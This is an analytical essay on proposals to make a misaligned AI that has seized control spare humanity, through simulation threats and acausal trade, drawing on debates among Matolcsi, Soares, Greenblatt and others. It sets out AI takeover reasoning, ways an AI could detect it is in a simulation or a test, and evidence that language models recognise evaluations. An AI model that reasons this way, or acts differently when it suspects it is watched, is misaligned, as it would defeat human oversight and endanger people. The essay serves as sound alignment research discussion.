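The AI might conclude that humans never had a realistic chance of solving alignment, which would make w very small. The successful civilisation could respond by running more simulations or offering the AI more, but Matolcsi also suggests ways to make the AI doubt its conclusion. Some simulations could contain humans who are less competent and worse coordinated than the simulators were, so that an AI that sees such humans would suspect that more capable ones exist outside. Others could have a far smaller reachable universe, so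 that an AI would think a small part of the outside world might be worth more than everything it could see. The simulators could also interfere with the AI's reasoning to make it underestimate humans, so that an AI in the real world couldn't trust a low estimate either. Matolcsi is not sure that this last method would be ethical.

### Nelson's and Turchin's versions

In Nelson's 2007 plan, the only penalty for a rogue AI that failed the test was that it would stop running. This gives an AI a reason to behave well only if it cares about continuing to run inside a simulation. For a paperclipper that counts only real paperclips, R is zero, so it should take everything unless it is certain that its world is fake. Donald Hobson made this objection in a comment on an early version of Turchin's paper, arguing that an AI that values only what happens in the real world will act as if its world is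 real, because nothing it does matters if it isn't. Matolcsi's version avoids the objection by rewarding the AI with real planets.

Turchin keeps Nelson's penalty and makes it harsher. He asks any future benevolent AI to simulate the most likely rogue AIs in enormous numbers, and to switch off or severely punish those that don't treat humans well. He expects the benevolent AI to win any contest over who can run more simulations, because human lives are its main concern, whereas a rogue AI could imitate benevolence with about a millionth of its resources. His plan doesn't depend on humans succeeding on Earth, since a friendly AI anywhere in the universe could run the simulations.

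Turchin estimates that an AI should assign a probability of at least 0.5 to being in a simulation. If it is in one, the probability that the simulation is a test of its behaviour should be 0.1, and if it is such a test, the probability that the test is about whether it harms its creators should also be 0.1. The product is 0.5%, so Turchin concludes that the AI should use at least 0.5% of its resources to make sure nobody switches it off. If treating humans well takes only a millionth of its resources, the AI gets back at least 5,000 times what it uses.

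This calculation assumes that an AI switched off inside a simulation loses everything it values, which Hobson denies. If the AI values only real resources, the same 0.5% can be used in Matolcsi's condition instead. The reward then has to be more than 199 times what the AI gives up, so ten planets for one would be far too little. The three probabilities are also guesses, although Turchin presents them as minimum values.

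He gives Hobson several replies. Aliens might be watching an AI in the real world, perhaps keeping Earth as a kind of zoo, and might refuse to deal with it later if it had betrayed its makers. Simulations might also run by the laws of nature with nobody hosting them, in which case they are the only reality and the AI has reason not to ignore them. And developers may test an AI in a simulation before releasing it, so an AI that fails will never act in the real world. The prospect of release gives even Hobson's AI a reason to behave well in a simulation. But this reason applies after a takeover only if the AI believes its own developers could fake a whole conquered world, which is much less plausible than a civilisation that owns galaxies doing so.

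### Telling a simulation from reality

Soares argued that humans at their present level of technology couldn't fool a superintelligence about whether its world was real. Matolcsi agrees, but the simulators in his proposal would be descendants of humans, with vastly more computing power and the help of their own superintelligences.

An AI in a simulation could still look for flaws in it. It could run a computation that it expected to take the simulators a prohibitive amount of computing power, or build smarter successors to examine its data for signs of forgery. It could also send probes to distant stars, so that the simulators would have to simulate much more of the sky. Matolcsi's rule about timing is meant to deter such tests. An AI that runs them before binding itself loses the reward, so an AI that wants the reward has to decide while it is still uncertain whether it is in a simulation.

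The rule can't stop the AI from using the evidence it already has. Suppose an AI starts with even odds that it is in a rewarding simulation, then notices that the data it already has are 100 times more likely if its world is real. Its credence that it is in the simulation falls to about 1%. The reward would then have to be more than 100 times what the AI gives up, and ten planets would no longer be enough. Simulators therefore have to make the simulation convincing to the AI as it is on the day it takes over, with everything it learned in training.

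In the comments on Matolcsi's post, Soares wrote that even a superintelligence would find it hard to fool another superintelligence, unless the simulators intercepted the target's internal checks. He thought this would strain any trade. Another commenter argued that most of the worlds the simulators might invent would differ from any history that could really have happened, so a perfect reasoner that found no such differences would conclude that its world was real.

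Matolcsi has in mind an AI that has only just managed to take over, so it is far from a perfect reasoner. It wouldn't know what kinds of computer exist outside its world, or even whether the outside has the same physics. Simulators could also tamper with its senses and thoughts. Turchin suggests that they could make a small AI believe it had grown to the size of a galaxy, so even an AI that really was that size couldn't be sure it wasn't in a test. He also suggests nesting simulations inside each other, with a random number of levels, so that an AI that broke out of one couldn't be sure it had reached the real world.

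These replies seem strong if the AI has to decide what to do about humans early on. They seem weaker if it can become much more intelligent first, because the simulators would then have to simulate an equally intelligent AI, which would be harder. The AI may have to decide early, because an AI in a hurry would want to use Earth's surface for factories soon after taking over.

Present-day language models can often tell tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues gave models a mixture of test material and records of real use, and asked them which was which. Given one item of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for the human baseline. This is only weak evidence about whether an AI could recognise the simulations Matolcsi describes,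 because the people who wrote the tests had rarely tried hard to make them realistic, whereas his simulators could build the AI's entire world and train it there from the start. An AI that often suspects it is being tested might even help humans, because it may give a higher value to q.

### Why the simulators would reward kindness

Soares asked why simulators would reward kindness to humans and not something else. Matolcsi replies that the AI should consider who would want to simulate Earth at the time when powerful AI is being built. The obvious candidates are those who took over their universe from an Earth like this one, either humans with an aligned AI or a misaligned AI that defeated the humans. He thinks the humans have at least as much reason to run such simulations as the misaligned AI does. If so, the chance that the simulators are friendly to humans is at least as high as the chance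 that humans win.

The AI may have only a low chance of being in a simulation that rewards it for sparing humans, but it can ignore any simulators who don't care what it does. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that it is in a rewarding simulation and a 90% chance that its world is real. If the reward is ten planets and sparing humans means giving up one planet in the real world, the AI gains 1 planet on average and loses 0.9. Now suppose that someone else runs so many simulations without rewards that they make up nine-tenths of all the places where the AI might be. The two probabilities fall to 1% and 9%, so the average gain falls to 0.1 planets and the average loss to 0.09. Sparing humans is still better because both fall by the same factor.

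Simulators who reward something other than sparing humans are more of a problem. Let q′ be the AI's credence that it is in a simulation whose owners give it R′ for ruthlessness, and b its credence that its world is real. Sparing humans is then worthwhile for the AI only if qR > q′R′ + bC. Suppose R and R′ are ten planets each, C is one planet, q is 20%, q′ is 10% and b is 70%. The AI's expected gain from sparing humans is 2 planets and its expected loss is 1.7, so it spares them. If q′ rises to 20% and b falls to 60%, the expected loss rises to 2.6 planets, so the AI kills them.

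One commenter noted that a victorious AI could run simulations of its own younger self to reassure it that ruthlessness is rewarded. The AI would have an advantage if humans rarely win. Suppose humans win in 1% of branches, by weight, and run a million simulations in each. AIs that win in the other 99% could match them by running only about 10,000 in each. Matolcsi replies that running simulations takes relatively few resources, and that the AI would also have to offer larger rewards than humans do. Some humans would give up far more than one planet to save one Earth, but a paperclipper with linear returns would never give up more for a planet than the planet was worth to it. The same reply applies to a paperclipper that offers rewards to AIs that start making paperclips.

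Another commenter suggested that the bidders might include descendants of crows or ancient crocodile-like reptiles, in histories where those animals evolved intelligence instead of humans. Since such histories would have split from ours long ago, they might have more branch weight than any in which humans succeed. Matolcsi thinks these bidders would have little interest in Earth. Many of the humans who might run his simulations once feared AI and wished that someone had made a plan like this, whereas the ancestors of these other species had no comparable fear of losing to primates. That is a good reason to expect humans to bid high for Earth, but other bidders may still want something from the AI that is unrelated to Earth.

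### An AI that ignores the argument

An AI might dismiss all of this and take the planet anyway. Matolcsi considers this one of the more serious ways his plan could fail. He guesses that an AI that dismissed abstract arguments so readily would struggle to escape from its developers and take over the world. But he notes that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never take a simulation argument seriously, and an AI might be similar. It could be good at working out how to defeat humans without being good at working out which world it is in.

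Some commenters thought that ignoring the argument would be the intelligent response. One said that humans are confused about how to reason from finding themselves in a particular situation, and that the proposal assumes an AI will share exactly the same confusion. Another said that an AI that accepted such arguments would be easy to exploit, since anyone could describe a powerful being who would reward it for handing over its resources. This commenter argued that others would discover the weakness and use it to defeat the AI long before it could take over.

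Greenblatt replied that the offer is not a trick, because an AI that accepts it gets more resources on average than one that refuses. This is right if q is high enough and the payers are real. The AI still needs a way to distinguish this offer from other stories about invisible benefactors. The best way is probably the argument about who would want to simulate Earth, because it gives a reason to expect a particular kind of simulator who wants a particular thing. No similar argument supports an invented benefactor who pays for burning down forests.

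Soares objected that if the plan works only on an AI with a particular flaw in how it reasons about simulations, someone has to make sure the AI has that flaw, and he saw no reason to think this would be easier than aligning it. The objection applies if the AI is persuaded by the mere number of simulations, but not if the rewards, weighted by branch, are worth more to the AI than what it gives up.

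### Goals that nobody would want to reward

A paperclipper is a convenient trading partner because paperclips do no harm. But AIs learn from human data, so one might have strong preferences about what happens to people or other conscious beings. Matolcsi finds this more likely than some other ways his plan could fail. He would give planets to an AI that wanted to fill them with rats on heroin, but giving ten planets to some AIs would be an atrocity. An AI's goals might also concern the particular humans in its world, and it might lose interest if it learned they were actors.

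He suggests that the simulators promise to look for something acceptable that the AI would value as much as doing what it wanted with ten planets. If it loved hunting foxes, they might give it 30 planets where it could hunt only robot foxes that feel nothing. The AI would be no worse off as long as it enjoyed hunting robots at least a third as much as hunting real foxes. If an AI would otherwise fill the universe with something terrible, the simulators might bargain for much more than Earth and offer it a lot to give up the worst of its plans.

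For some AIs, there may be no such compromise. An AI in the real world that knew its goals were of this kind could predict that no decent simulator would pay it, so q would be close to zero and it would have no reason to spare anyone. The AIs whose victory would be worst for humans are therefore also the hardest to bargain with.

### Whether anyone should run the simulations

If the people in the simulations were conscious, they would suffer a great deal, because they would live through something like human history and then an AI takeover that in some cases killed them. Matolcsi proposes a rule that everyone the simulators create should eventually be glad to have been created. He would prefer the simulated humans and animals to be philosophical zombies, which behave exactly like conscious beings but experience nothing, or characters played by volunteers from outside. If an AI could notice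 the difference, he would use conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough to make up for what they had been through. He acknowledges that not everyone believes an afterlife can make up for such suffering.

The AI itself can't be an actor, and the simulators can't avoid creating conscious AIs without weakening the plan. If they had a rule against simulating them, a conscious AI in the real world would know that its world was real. Matolcsi therefore wants even an AI that fails the test to end up content that it was created, and the server is partly for that purpose.

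The same difficulty affects any moral limit the simulators observe. Matolcsi gives the example of an AI that is constantly miserable because most of the universe isn't yet paperclips, but doesn't want to be switched off. No decent simulator would create such a mind, so an AI this miserable could infer that it was in the real world and free to kill everyone. He would accept this gap in the protection rather than break his rule, and he thinks such an AI is unlikely. An AI inside a simulation might also create a miserable being to see whether anyone stepped in, but this would count as testing, and the simulators would stop it.

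Greenblatt suggested avoiding much of the problem by predicting what an AI would do without simulating it in enough detail to create experiences. If the AI follows UDT or something similar, accurate predictions would be enough, and nobody would need to mislead it about where it was. Matolcsi isn't sure anyone could predict such a complicated mind without in effect running it. Predictions also wouldn't influence a CDT agent, which responds only if it thinks it may be in the simulation.

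If the argument can convince an AI that it may be in a simulation, it should have some force for human readers too. Matolcsi accepts this, although he says that knowing he is conscious is some evidence that he isn't one of the zombies he would prefer to use in the simulations. Some commenters replied that a zombie would say the same. Because the simulators in his proposal are testing the AI, Matolcsi could not find anything that people should do differently if they are in a simulation, apart from behaving decently.

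### How far Soares and Matolcsi changed their minds

Soares had only skimmed Matolcsi's proposal when he first replied to the post, and he assumed that the AI would have to give up its whole universe. In his example, humans survive in one billionth of the branches, by weight, and simulate the AI a trillion times there. If the AI counted copies, it would think it was 1,000 times more likely to be in a simulation than in reality. Soares said that the AI should still take everything, because even all the resources in a billionth of the branches are worth less than a universe in nearly all of them.

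Greenblatt pointed out that the AI would have to give up only one planet. Soares then added a note that this part of his criticism didn't apply. On his numbers, the AI gains by accepting. A trillion rewards of ten planets come to 10 trillion planets. Weighted by one in a billion, they are worth 10,000 planets, compared with a loss of just under one.

Soares still held that the simulations themselves contribute nothing. An AI that cares about the universe beyond its senses should ask how much it would receive in each branch, and the number of copies shouldn't influence it. If it cares instead about what its copies experience, then creating copies to influence it is a kind of threat, which Soares expects a sane AI to ignore. He thought this left only an offer from surviving humans to pay. Matolcsi largely agreed that this offer was the core of the plan for an AI that reasons well. He kept the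 simulations for AIs that might reason less well, and denied that they were threats, since he intends every AI to be better off for having been created.

They also disagreed about whether the simulators could reward the right AIs. One commenter calculated that if it takes 100 bits to describe an AI's goals, there are 2^100 possible AIs, or about 10^30, and no civilisation could give ten planets to each. Matolcsi answered that no single civilisation has to reward them all. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely goals, humans keep control of their AI in half of all branches, and each civilisation that does picks one goal at random and rewards an AI that has it. A paperclipper wins in one branch in 2,000, by weight, and humans reward a simulated paperclipper in another one in 2,000. The paperclipper therefore gives up one planet about as often as it gains ten, however many goals there are.

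Soares raised a harder version of this objection. He argued that simulators who had to guess which civilisations had fallen would mostly invent ones that never existed. He compared the civilisations that really fell to thin, wiggly curves on a disc. Someone who knows only the disc's shape will almost never pick a point on a curve. He thought the simulators could easily be left with 1,000 bits of uncertainty, and a payment spread over 2^1000 possible civilisations would be worth practically nothing to any one AI.

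Matolcsi offered Soares a bet on the question, to be settled by a panel of judges, and Soares changed his mind while they were working out the terms. He wrote that his argument about the simulators' uncertainty had been "straightforwardly incorrect", for two reasons. Simulators could wait until a species in their own region of space was about to launch a misaligned AI, and use that real case instead of guessing. Even if they had to guess, an AI that couldn't tell whether its history was real or invented should still accept the offer, as long as simulated AIs didn't differ from real ones in their goals. If all such AIs accept, they control more in total, so each can expect to control more.

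Soares still thinks the scheme amounts to aliens buying humans from the AI that defeated them. Simulators who planned to pay two stars to an AI that had given one to its makers could instead introduce themselves, buy the makers for one star, and hand over the second as a gift. He expects many buyers would act on a whim, not because of any bargain with humans, so the result might be strange and not especially nice. But he accepted that buyers who feel bound by a bargain are not rare enough to ignore. Matolcsi would also still run simulations, so that an AI that found no friendly aliens nearby would have some reason to spare its humans.

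Matolcsi changed his position too. He had offered to firmly commit to carrying out the plan if he lived to see humans succeed, but commenters warned him that strong promises about acausal trade might be dangerous, and some doubted that he could bind his future self at all. He now promises only to remember how frightening the time before success was and, if nobody has found a serious reason against the plan, to argue for it and contribute resources to it. He also said he would now put more emphasis on insurance, in which young civilisations that don't yet know their chances agree that those that succeed will rescue those that fail.

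He believes that deciding today to pay is evidence that luckier humans will decide the same, so people who decide this can take some credit for being saved. Soares compared this to a child who watches a firefighter carry someone out of a burning building and says he would do the same if he were big and strong. The child and the firefighter may reason a little alike, but the child deserves almost none of the credit. The comparison is fair if the payers are distant strangers, but less so if they are the same people in a branch that split off a few years ago. Soares doubts that many of those people survive in any branch close enough to ours.

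## The price of sparing humanity and who could afford it

The price of sparing humanity depends on how much an AI gives up by doing so, and on how often humans succeed at aligning AI and can pay. Matolcsi's offer of ten planets for one was only an illustration.

### What the AI gives up

Earth and its sunlight are the smallest part of what an AI would give up by sparing humanity. The reachable universe contains about 20 billion galaxies and at least 10^21 stars, so one star with all its planets is at most one part in 10^21 of it. Earth intercepts only about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light, and an AI would not need that light until it had surrounded most of the Sun with collectors. Commenters on Matolcsi's proposal agreed that the larger losses come much earlier, while the AI is still building up its industry.

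Most of those early losses come from delay. The fastest way to start colonising space may be to turn all of Earth into a probe factory, which would make it uninhabitable. An AI that keeps Earth habitable might have to start later, and every year some galaxies pass out of reach for good because the universe's expansion is accelerating.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that a signal leaving Earth now at the speed of light could eventually reach galaxies that are currently up to 16.5 billion light years away. Waiting a year shortens that distance by about one light year. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the reachable universe shrinks by about three parts in 16.5 billion, or one part in 5.5 billion. Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, gives the yearly loss as "about one part in five billion", which Matolcsi translates into three galaxies.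 These figures assume that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard model of cosmology predicts. Ord says the evidence for that model is strong but the question isn't settled. If the expansion did not keep accelerating, these limits might not exist, and the AI would lose much less by delaying.

A rival civilisation expanding towards Earth would increase the AI's loss from delay by taking space that the AI could have reached first. Matolcsi argues that the nearest such civilisation is probably at least 100 million light years away, because if they were more common, one would already have conquered Earth. He concludes that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the space it could have reached. If rivals were approaching from every side at exactly that distance, the loss would be about three times as large, but his figure is accurate enough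 for estimating the price.

Greenblatt gives a lower estimate in *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He thinks keeping people alive would probably slow an AI's expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, and would reduce the AI's eventual resources by well under a billionth in total. A month's delay would lose the AI one part in 60 billion of those resources at Ord's rate, or about one part in 1.2 billion, just under a billionth, at Matolcsi's higher rate. Greenblatt expects that preserving Earth's environment as well would still take less than a billionth, and that keeping humans only as uploads (digital copies of their brains) might take a trillionth or less.

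Greenblatt makes exceptions for AIs that are impatient or in a race. An AI that valued each year's resources 10% less than the previous year's would lose almost 1% of everything it cared about if it were delayed by a month. He notes that such an AI would also have less reason to take over, and more reason to accept a deal from humans beforehand. If several AIs were racing to expand and couldn't coordinate, one that held back for the sake of humans might lose a large share to the others.

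Habryka, another commenter on Matolcsi's post, thinks that keeping Earth habitable would constrain an AI far more than these figures suggest. An AI that can't convert its home planet into the best possible base remains vulnerable for longer to threats such as an asteroid or a second hostile AI that someone might build. Even a small risk of this kind would matter more than delay. If sparing humans raised the AI's chance of losing everything by one in a million, the AI would lose as much in expectation as it would from 5,000 years of delay at Ord's rate.

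Matolcsi had already argued in the post that a sensible AI would need time to think before launching probes it might lose control of, and that it could put its factories on Mars. In reply to Habryka, he accepted that the takeover might be very violent, but he didn't see how hunting down everyone in Argentina would help. Habryka accepted that sparing humanity might not require that much of an AI whose victory was already guaranteed, though he still thought it would require too much to be worthwhile. Greenblatt made a similar distinction, saying that it would take much more than one part in 10 million to change how an AI takes over, and not just what it does once it has nearly complete control. The low estimates therefore seem reasonable only for an AI that has already secured its victory.

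### How much the payer must offer

Let s be the branch weight of the histories in which humans keep control of their AI, and f the branch weight of the histories in which a misaligned AI wins. Let C be what the AI gives up by sparing humans, and X the total that a successful civilisation pays to AIs that spare them. An AI with a policy of sparing humans loses C with weight f and gains X with weight s. If it has linear returns, it should accept when sX is greater than fC, or

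X > (f/s)C.

If s is 0.1, f is 0.9 and C is one planet, X must be more than nine planets, so ten would be just enough.

The number of simulations doesn't affect the price, because dividing X among more of them raises the odds that the AI is in one but shrinks each reward by the same factor.

Soares accepted an equivalent condition in his exchange with Greenblatt. He agreed that survivors offer the AI something worth having if their share of reality, multiplied by the share of their universe they would give, exceeds what the AI gives up.

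The table gives the minimum payment for three of the costs discussed above, assuming that a misaligned AI wins in every history where humans don't. The last two columns are shares of one reachable universe.

| Branch weight of human success | AI gives up one planet | AI loses a year at Ord's rate | AI loses a year with rivals nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 planet | 1 part in 5 billion | 1 part in 100 million |
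| 0.1 | 9 planets | 1 part in 560 million | 1 part in 11 million |
| 1 in a million | 1 million planets | 1 part in 5,000 | 1 part in 100 |
| 1 in a billion | 1 billion planets | one-fifth | 10 universes |
| 2^−75 | 4 × 10^22 planets | 8 trillion universes | 400 trillion universes |

Matolcsi suggests that humans could quite easily set aside one part in 10 million of their resources for such payments. If humans succeed in a tenth of histories, that is just enough to cover a year's delay, even with rivals nearby. If they succeed in one history in a billion, it would still pay for a planet, but not for a year's delay with rivals nearby.

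### Soares's objection from quantum branches

In the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, quantum events continually split history into branches, and s is the weight of the branches in which humans solve alignment. Soares thinks people shouldn't confuse s with their own estimate of humanity's chance of success. An estimate of 20%, for example, might reflect uncertainty about facts that are the same in every branch, such as how difficult alignment is. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that alignment is easy enough for a clumsy civilisation to manage, or so hard that ours has almost no chance. Humans survive in nearly every branch if it is easy, but in almost none if it is hard. In the hard case, those who fail have very few counterparts who succeeded and could rescue them.

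Soares first raised this in the comments on *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. If humans would have needed 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, to succeed, then s is 2^−75 and the AI would want about 4 × 10^22 planets in return for one. The reachable universe has 10^21 stars, so meeting that demand would require about 40 planets per star. He chose 75 because that is roughly where survivors could no longer trade their whole universe for a single star. He guessed that the true weight is far lower for survivors whom the victims would regard as themselves.

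Matolcsi answered that there is no reason to start counting so late. The payers can be different people from those who failed, as long as they come from a civilisation similar enough that some of its members would also think of paying, so the relevant weight might be that of human success counted from 200 years ago. Soares agreed that the odds improve a great deal if the count starts earlier. Quantum fluctuations can influence which children people have, so 75 of them over 50 years could produce a very different population. He thought it very likely that fewer than 75 would have been enough to save humanity if they had started 50 years ago, but guessed that more than 75 would be needed starting from 2024.

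He also pointed out that going further back means survivors have less in common with the people who failed, and have many more failed populations to consider. Matolcsi replied that there are also more survivors to share the cost, so only the ratio of failures to survivors matters. Matolcsi is right about the price. If humans succeed in a tenth of all histories since 1824, each successful civilisation has to pay for nine failed ones, however many histories there are. But his argument doesn't guarantee that a civilisation will be willing to pay for people it may regard as strangers.

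Matolcsi thought the world was too chaotic, even over a few years, for s to be as low as 2^−75. A nuclear attack on Taiwan might halt chip production, or the president of El Salvador might hear a good pitch for genetically enhanced babies and legalise the experiments. Greenblatt added an argument based on Soares's own career, supposing that Soares's work reduces the chance of an AI takeover by one in 10 billion. If the reduction were much smaller, Soares might do more good by working on something else. Whether he was born at all depended on perhaps one quantum coin toss about 35 years earlier, so a single toss can shift the odds by one in 10 billion, which is more than a trillion times 2^−75. Greenblatt also considered starting only ten years back. He supposed that about ten tosses could spare a researcher an illness and so give him an extra week of work, which by the same reasoning would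 shift the odds by one in 10 trillion.

Greenblatt admitted that this argument averages over different possibilities about how hard alignment is. Soares was talking about the worlds where humans fail badly, and he said his work was aimed at the others, so both could be right. A career can be worthwhile because the outcome might be close, even if it was never close in most of the worlds where humans lose. Greenblatt's figure isn't very reassuring for trade either, because if s were one in 10 billion, compensating for a year's delay at Ord's rate would take two whole universes.

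An AI that has just won may not know whether the outcome was close. Suppose it thinks alignment was equally likely to be easy, with humans succeeding in 90% of branches, or hard, with humans practically never succeeding. If it chooses a policy before finding out which, it gains 0.45X and gives up 0.55C in expectation by sparing humans, so X has to be only about 1.2 times C. If it first learns that alignment was hard, no compensation that humans could offer would be enough. One commenter noted that an AI could not learn this without gathering evidence about how intelligent humans are, and Matolcsi's rules require it to commit before it investigates very far. But if the difficulty of alignment is a mathematical fact, an AI in the hard case would be giving up a planet in return for compensation in a world that could not have existed. A UDT agent might accept this, but an agent that cares only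 about branches that exist would want to find out first whether alignment was hard.

One reader of Redwood Research's post agreed with Soares and saw only about a 1% chance that trade with luckier human branches would give an AI reason to care about humans. He expects that if humans fail, they will have failed in almost every branch, leaving the few survivors very little to bargain with. Nobody can tell from the evidence so far whether s is closer to one in ten or one in a trillion, and this uncertainty affects the price far more than uncertainty about C does.

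### Paying AIs with different goals

The AIs that might win could have different goals, such as making paperclips or gold obelisks, although the condition assumes they all have the same one. Different goals don't raise the total price if the payer can match its payments to them. Suppose that AIs with goal i win with weight f_i. They require a payment of (f_i/s)C, and these payments add up to (f/s)C because the weights sum to f. If there are nine goals, each with a weight of 0.1, and s is also 0.1, the payer offers each kind of AI a little over one planet, so the total is still just over nine planets.

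The payer needs to know how common each goal is, but not which AI won in any particular branch. Matolcsi thinks the payer could find this out by simulating how human civilisations create misaligned AIs. If it gets the proportions wrong, it has to spend more or protect fewer people. Suppose that paperclippers and staple-makers each win with weight 0.45, humans keep control with weight 0.1, and each kind of AI requires 4.5 planets to spare humanity. A payer that has nine planets to spend, but wrongly gives 90% of them to paperclippers, gives them 8.1, which is more than they require. The staple-makers get only 0.9, so they have no reason to spare anyone. If the payer kept the same split, it would have to spend 45 planets in total to give the staple-makers 4.5.

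Payments can also be wasted on AIs that never win anywhere. If only a fraction m of the spending reaches goals that real AIs have, the price rises to (f/s)C/m. If s is 0.1 and m is one in a thousand, saving a planet takes 9,000 planets, still a tiny share of a universe. But if m is one in a billion, paying for a year's delay at Ord's rate takes almost two universes. As the previous section described, Soares withdrew his argument that simulators' ignorance would make trade impossible, so a fraction this small now looks less likely.

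### Why linear returns leave nothing to trade

Even if humans have enough to offer, they also need a reason to trade. Let k be the number of planets in their own universe that successful humans value as much as one spared Earth in the AI's universe. Humans gain from the trade if fk > sX, and the AI gains if sX > fC. Both can be true only if k > C, with C also measured in planets. The branch weights cancel out of this condition, so they determine whether humans have enough to offer but not whether they should want the trade.

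A total utilitarian with linear returns would value a planet full of happy people the same in either universe, so k is about 1. The AI has to give up a planet, so C is at least 1 and there is nothing to gain from the trade. If the AI also loses three galaxies through delay, the trade is a large loss. Soares suspected that k might be below 1. He guessed that one big universe is more than twice as good as two small ones, because two people can have more fun in the same room than in separate rooms.

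Even people who want more copies of Earth might do better to make them in their own universe. Habryka wasn't sure he would rather save humans in a lost universe than build a replica of Earth in the universe he controlled, which would be much easier. Another commenter suggested that successful humans could simulate many possible histories, look for people who were about to die and bring them out to live in the real world. Soares also thought distant sympathisers might run such rescue simulations instead of paying an AI, to save the transaction costs. Only people who care whether the original Earth survives where it is have a reason to pay more than a replica or rescue simulation would cost.

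The same result limits the competition that humans face from other AIs. Soares imagined a staple-maker that had won in one branch and offered to turn its last two planets into paperclips if a paperclipper elsewhere would turn its last planet into staples. If both have linear returns, whatever one gains from this trade, weighted by the probability of each branch, the other loses, so a rational staple-maker wouldn't make an offer that benefits the paperclipper. Two such AIs could still gain by making objects that serve both their goals. If each object were worth 60% of a paperclip to one and 60% of a staple to the other, and the AIs were equally likely to win, each would end up with 1.2 times what it could get alone. Matolcsi pointed out that deals like this wouldn't interfere with a bid for Earth.

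### Insurance for a civilisation with diminishing returns

If humans instead have diminishing returns to resources, they would want to move some from the histories where they win everything to those where they lose everything. An AI with linear returns would be willing to insure them, because it cares only about the average amount it gets across histories.

At fair odds, the share of the universe that humans give the AI where they win, multiplied by s, equals the share they receive where they lose, multiplied by f. Suppose humans want the same share, y, in both outcomes, so they give the AI 1 − y where they win. If f is 1 − s, then s(1 − y) = (1 − s)y, which gives y = s. Humans therefore get a share s of the universe whether they win or lose. If s is 0.2, they keep 20% and give the AI 80% where they win, and the AI leaves them 20% where it wins.

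With or without insurance, the AI averages 80% of a universe and humans average 20%. But humans may value the insured result much more. If the value of a share is its square root, then without insurance humans get a value of 1 with a weight of 0.2 and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.2. With insurance they get the square root of 0.2, or about 0.45, in both outcomes.

The first small amount of insurance is the most valuable. In the same example, receiving one part in 100 million of the universe where the AI wins would add about 20,000 times as much value as humans would give up in return where they win. A civilisation whose returns diminish more slowly, or only at very small scales, might therefore want to save Earth without wanting to share the rest of the universe. One commenter on Matolcsi's post drew a similar conclusion from ordinary bargaining. If Alice and Bob are about to fight over a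 pie and Alice would almost certainly win, Bob can expect to settle for a small share, roughly in proportion to his chance of winning. The commenter warned that humanity's share might keep it alive for only one year instead of a billion.

This result is idealized. It assumes that both sides agree on s, and that the AI responds to the offer and keeps the agreement. It also assumes that no resources are lost in the exchange, so the AI gives up only the share it leaves to humans and the successful humans waste nothing on the wrong goals. The successful humans must value the survival of those who failed as if it were their own. The calculation also leaves out any loss to the AI from delay or extra risk. Even if all these assumptions hold, insurance doesn't increase the average resources humans control across branches. Habryka described such trades as a possible multiplier on success, which wouldn't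 change which actions are worth taking.

An AI with diminishing returns of its own would accept less in exchange for sparing humanity. Matolcsi considers one that wants only to survive or to complete some limited task. He would guarantee its survival outside the simulation if it handed power to a successor aligned with humans, allow it a 50% chance if it merely spared them, and allow it at most 25% if it did neither. If the AI has a 10% credence that it is in such a simulation, handing over power would add five percentage points to its chance of survival compared with merely sparing humans. It should do so if it is at least 94% confident that the successor would protect it in the real world. Greenblatt objected that other civilisations would also make offers to such an AI, so humans would have to offer more. Matolcsi agreed that this made his more ambitious plan less likely to work.

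### Whether anyone would choose to pay

Matolcsi supports the deal because he doesn't want an AI to kill his friends and their children, and he thinks enough other people feel the same way. He says the deal doesn't appeal to the utilitarian part of his morality, and he doesn't claim that a total utilitarian should make it. If the universe were divided equally among everyone alive today, each person would get more than two galaxies, and 80 people could together provide one part in 100 million by giving up their entire shares. Matolcsi adds that it would take somewhat more than this if humans succeed less than half the time. At a success rate of one in ten, it would take 720 people giving up their entire shares, or 720,000 people giving up a thousandth each.

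If too few people contributed, the AI would turn the offer down and humans would get no protection. The successful civilisation wouldn't lose anything in that case, because it rewards only AIs that accept. People could therefore safely promise to contribute on condition that enough others did.

It is harder to know whether they would still want to contribute after humans had succeeded. Matolcsi worries that after a million years of safety, he might decide that ten planets were too much to give up for people he no longer feared for. A commenter compared his commitment to a child's promise to spend his adult fortune on comic books. Matolcsi replied that if the child had solemnly promised only one part in 100 million of his fortune, the adult would probably keep the promise. The commenter doubted the comparison with money, because rich people today value an extra dollar less once they have bought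 most of what they need. Utilitarians in the far future could use every extra galaxy to create more of what they value, so giving up one part in 100 million would be a much greater sacrifice for them.

In Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt says that a small fraction of those who could rescue us could be enough to do so, even if nearly everyone else preferred to spend their resources on something else. Whether this minority could act depends on who controls resources in a successful future. To Matolcsi, Soares's comments seemed to imply that humans would eventually converge on a single view of what is good. Matolcsi replied that a future with no dissenters, or one that didn't let them act on their values, would not sound very glorious to him. A single authority with linear returns that decided how to use every galaxy would offer nothing in trade for Earth, but if people owned their galaxies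 individually, a few hundred dissenters might be able to offer enough.

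## Payment and cooperation by alien civilisations

Alien civilisations, as well as luckier humans, might pay an AI to spare its makers. If the universe is large enough, many other intelligent species have evolved, and some may have built AIs that do what they want. A species more cautious than humans, or better at acting together, could have succeeded even if humans fail in practically every quantum branch. Soares's objection about those branches is therefore weaker when the payers are aliens.

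As in the human case, the amount needed depends on how many species fail for each one that succeeds. If only one species in a thousand succeeds, and each AI gives up one planet by sparing its makers, the successful species has to offer a little over 999 planets. Compensating all 999 AIs for a year's delay at Ord's rate would take about one part in 5 million of its resources. Aliens could easily spare that, but they would also have to want to spend it on species they have never met.

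### Why aliens might buy something else

In *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, Soares asks, "Why us, rather than giant gold obelisks?" He doubts that distant beings' concern for one defeated species would outweigh everything else they care about, even if the AI had to give up only a star system.

Soares also argues that paperclips take the fewest resources to make in a universe that already has a paperclipper in it, and that flourishing civilisations take the fewest in universes with aligned AIs. He was discussing the purchase of half a universe, but the point also applies to small purchases.

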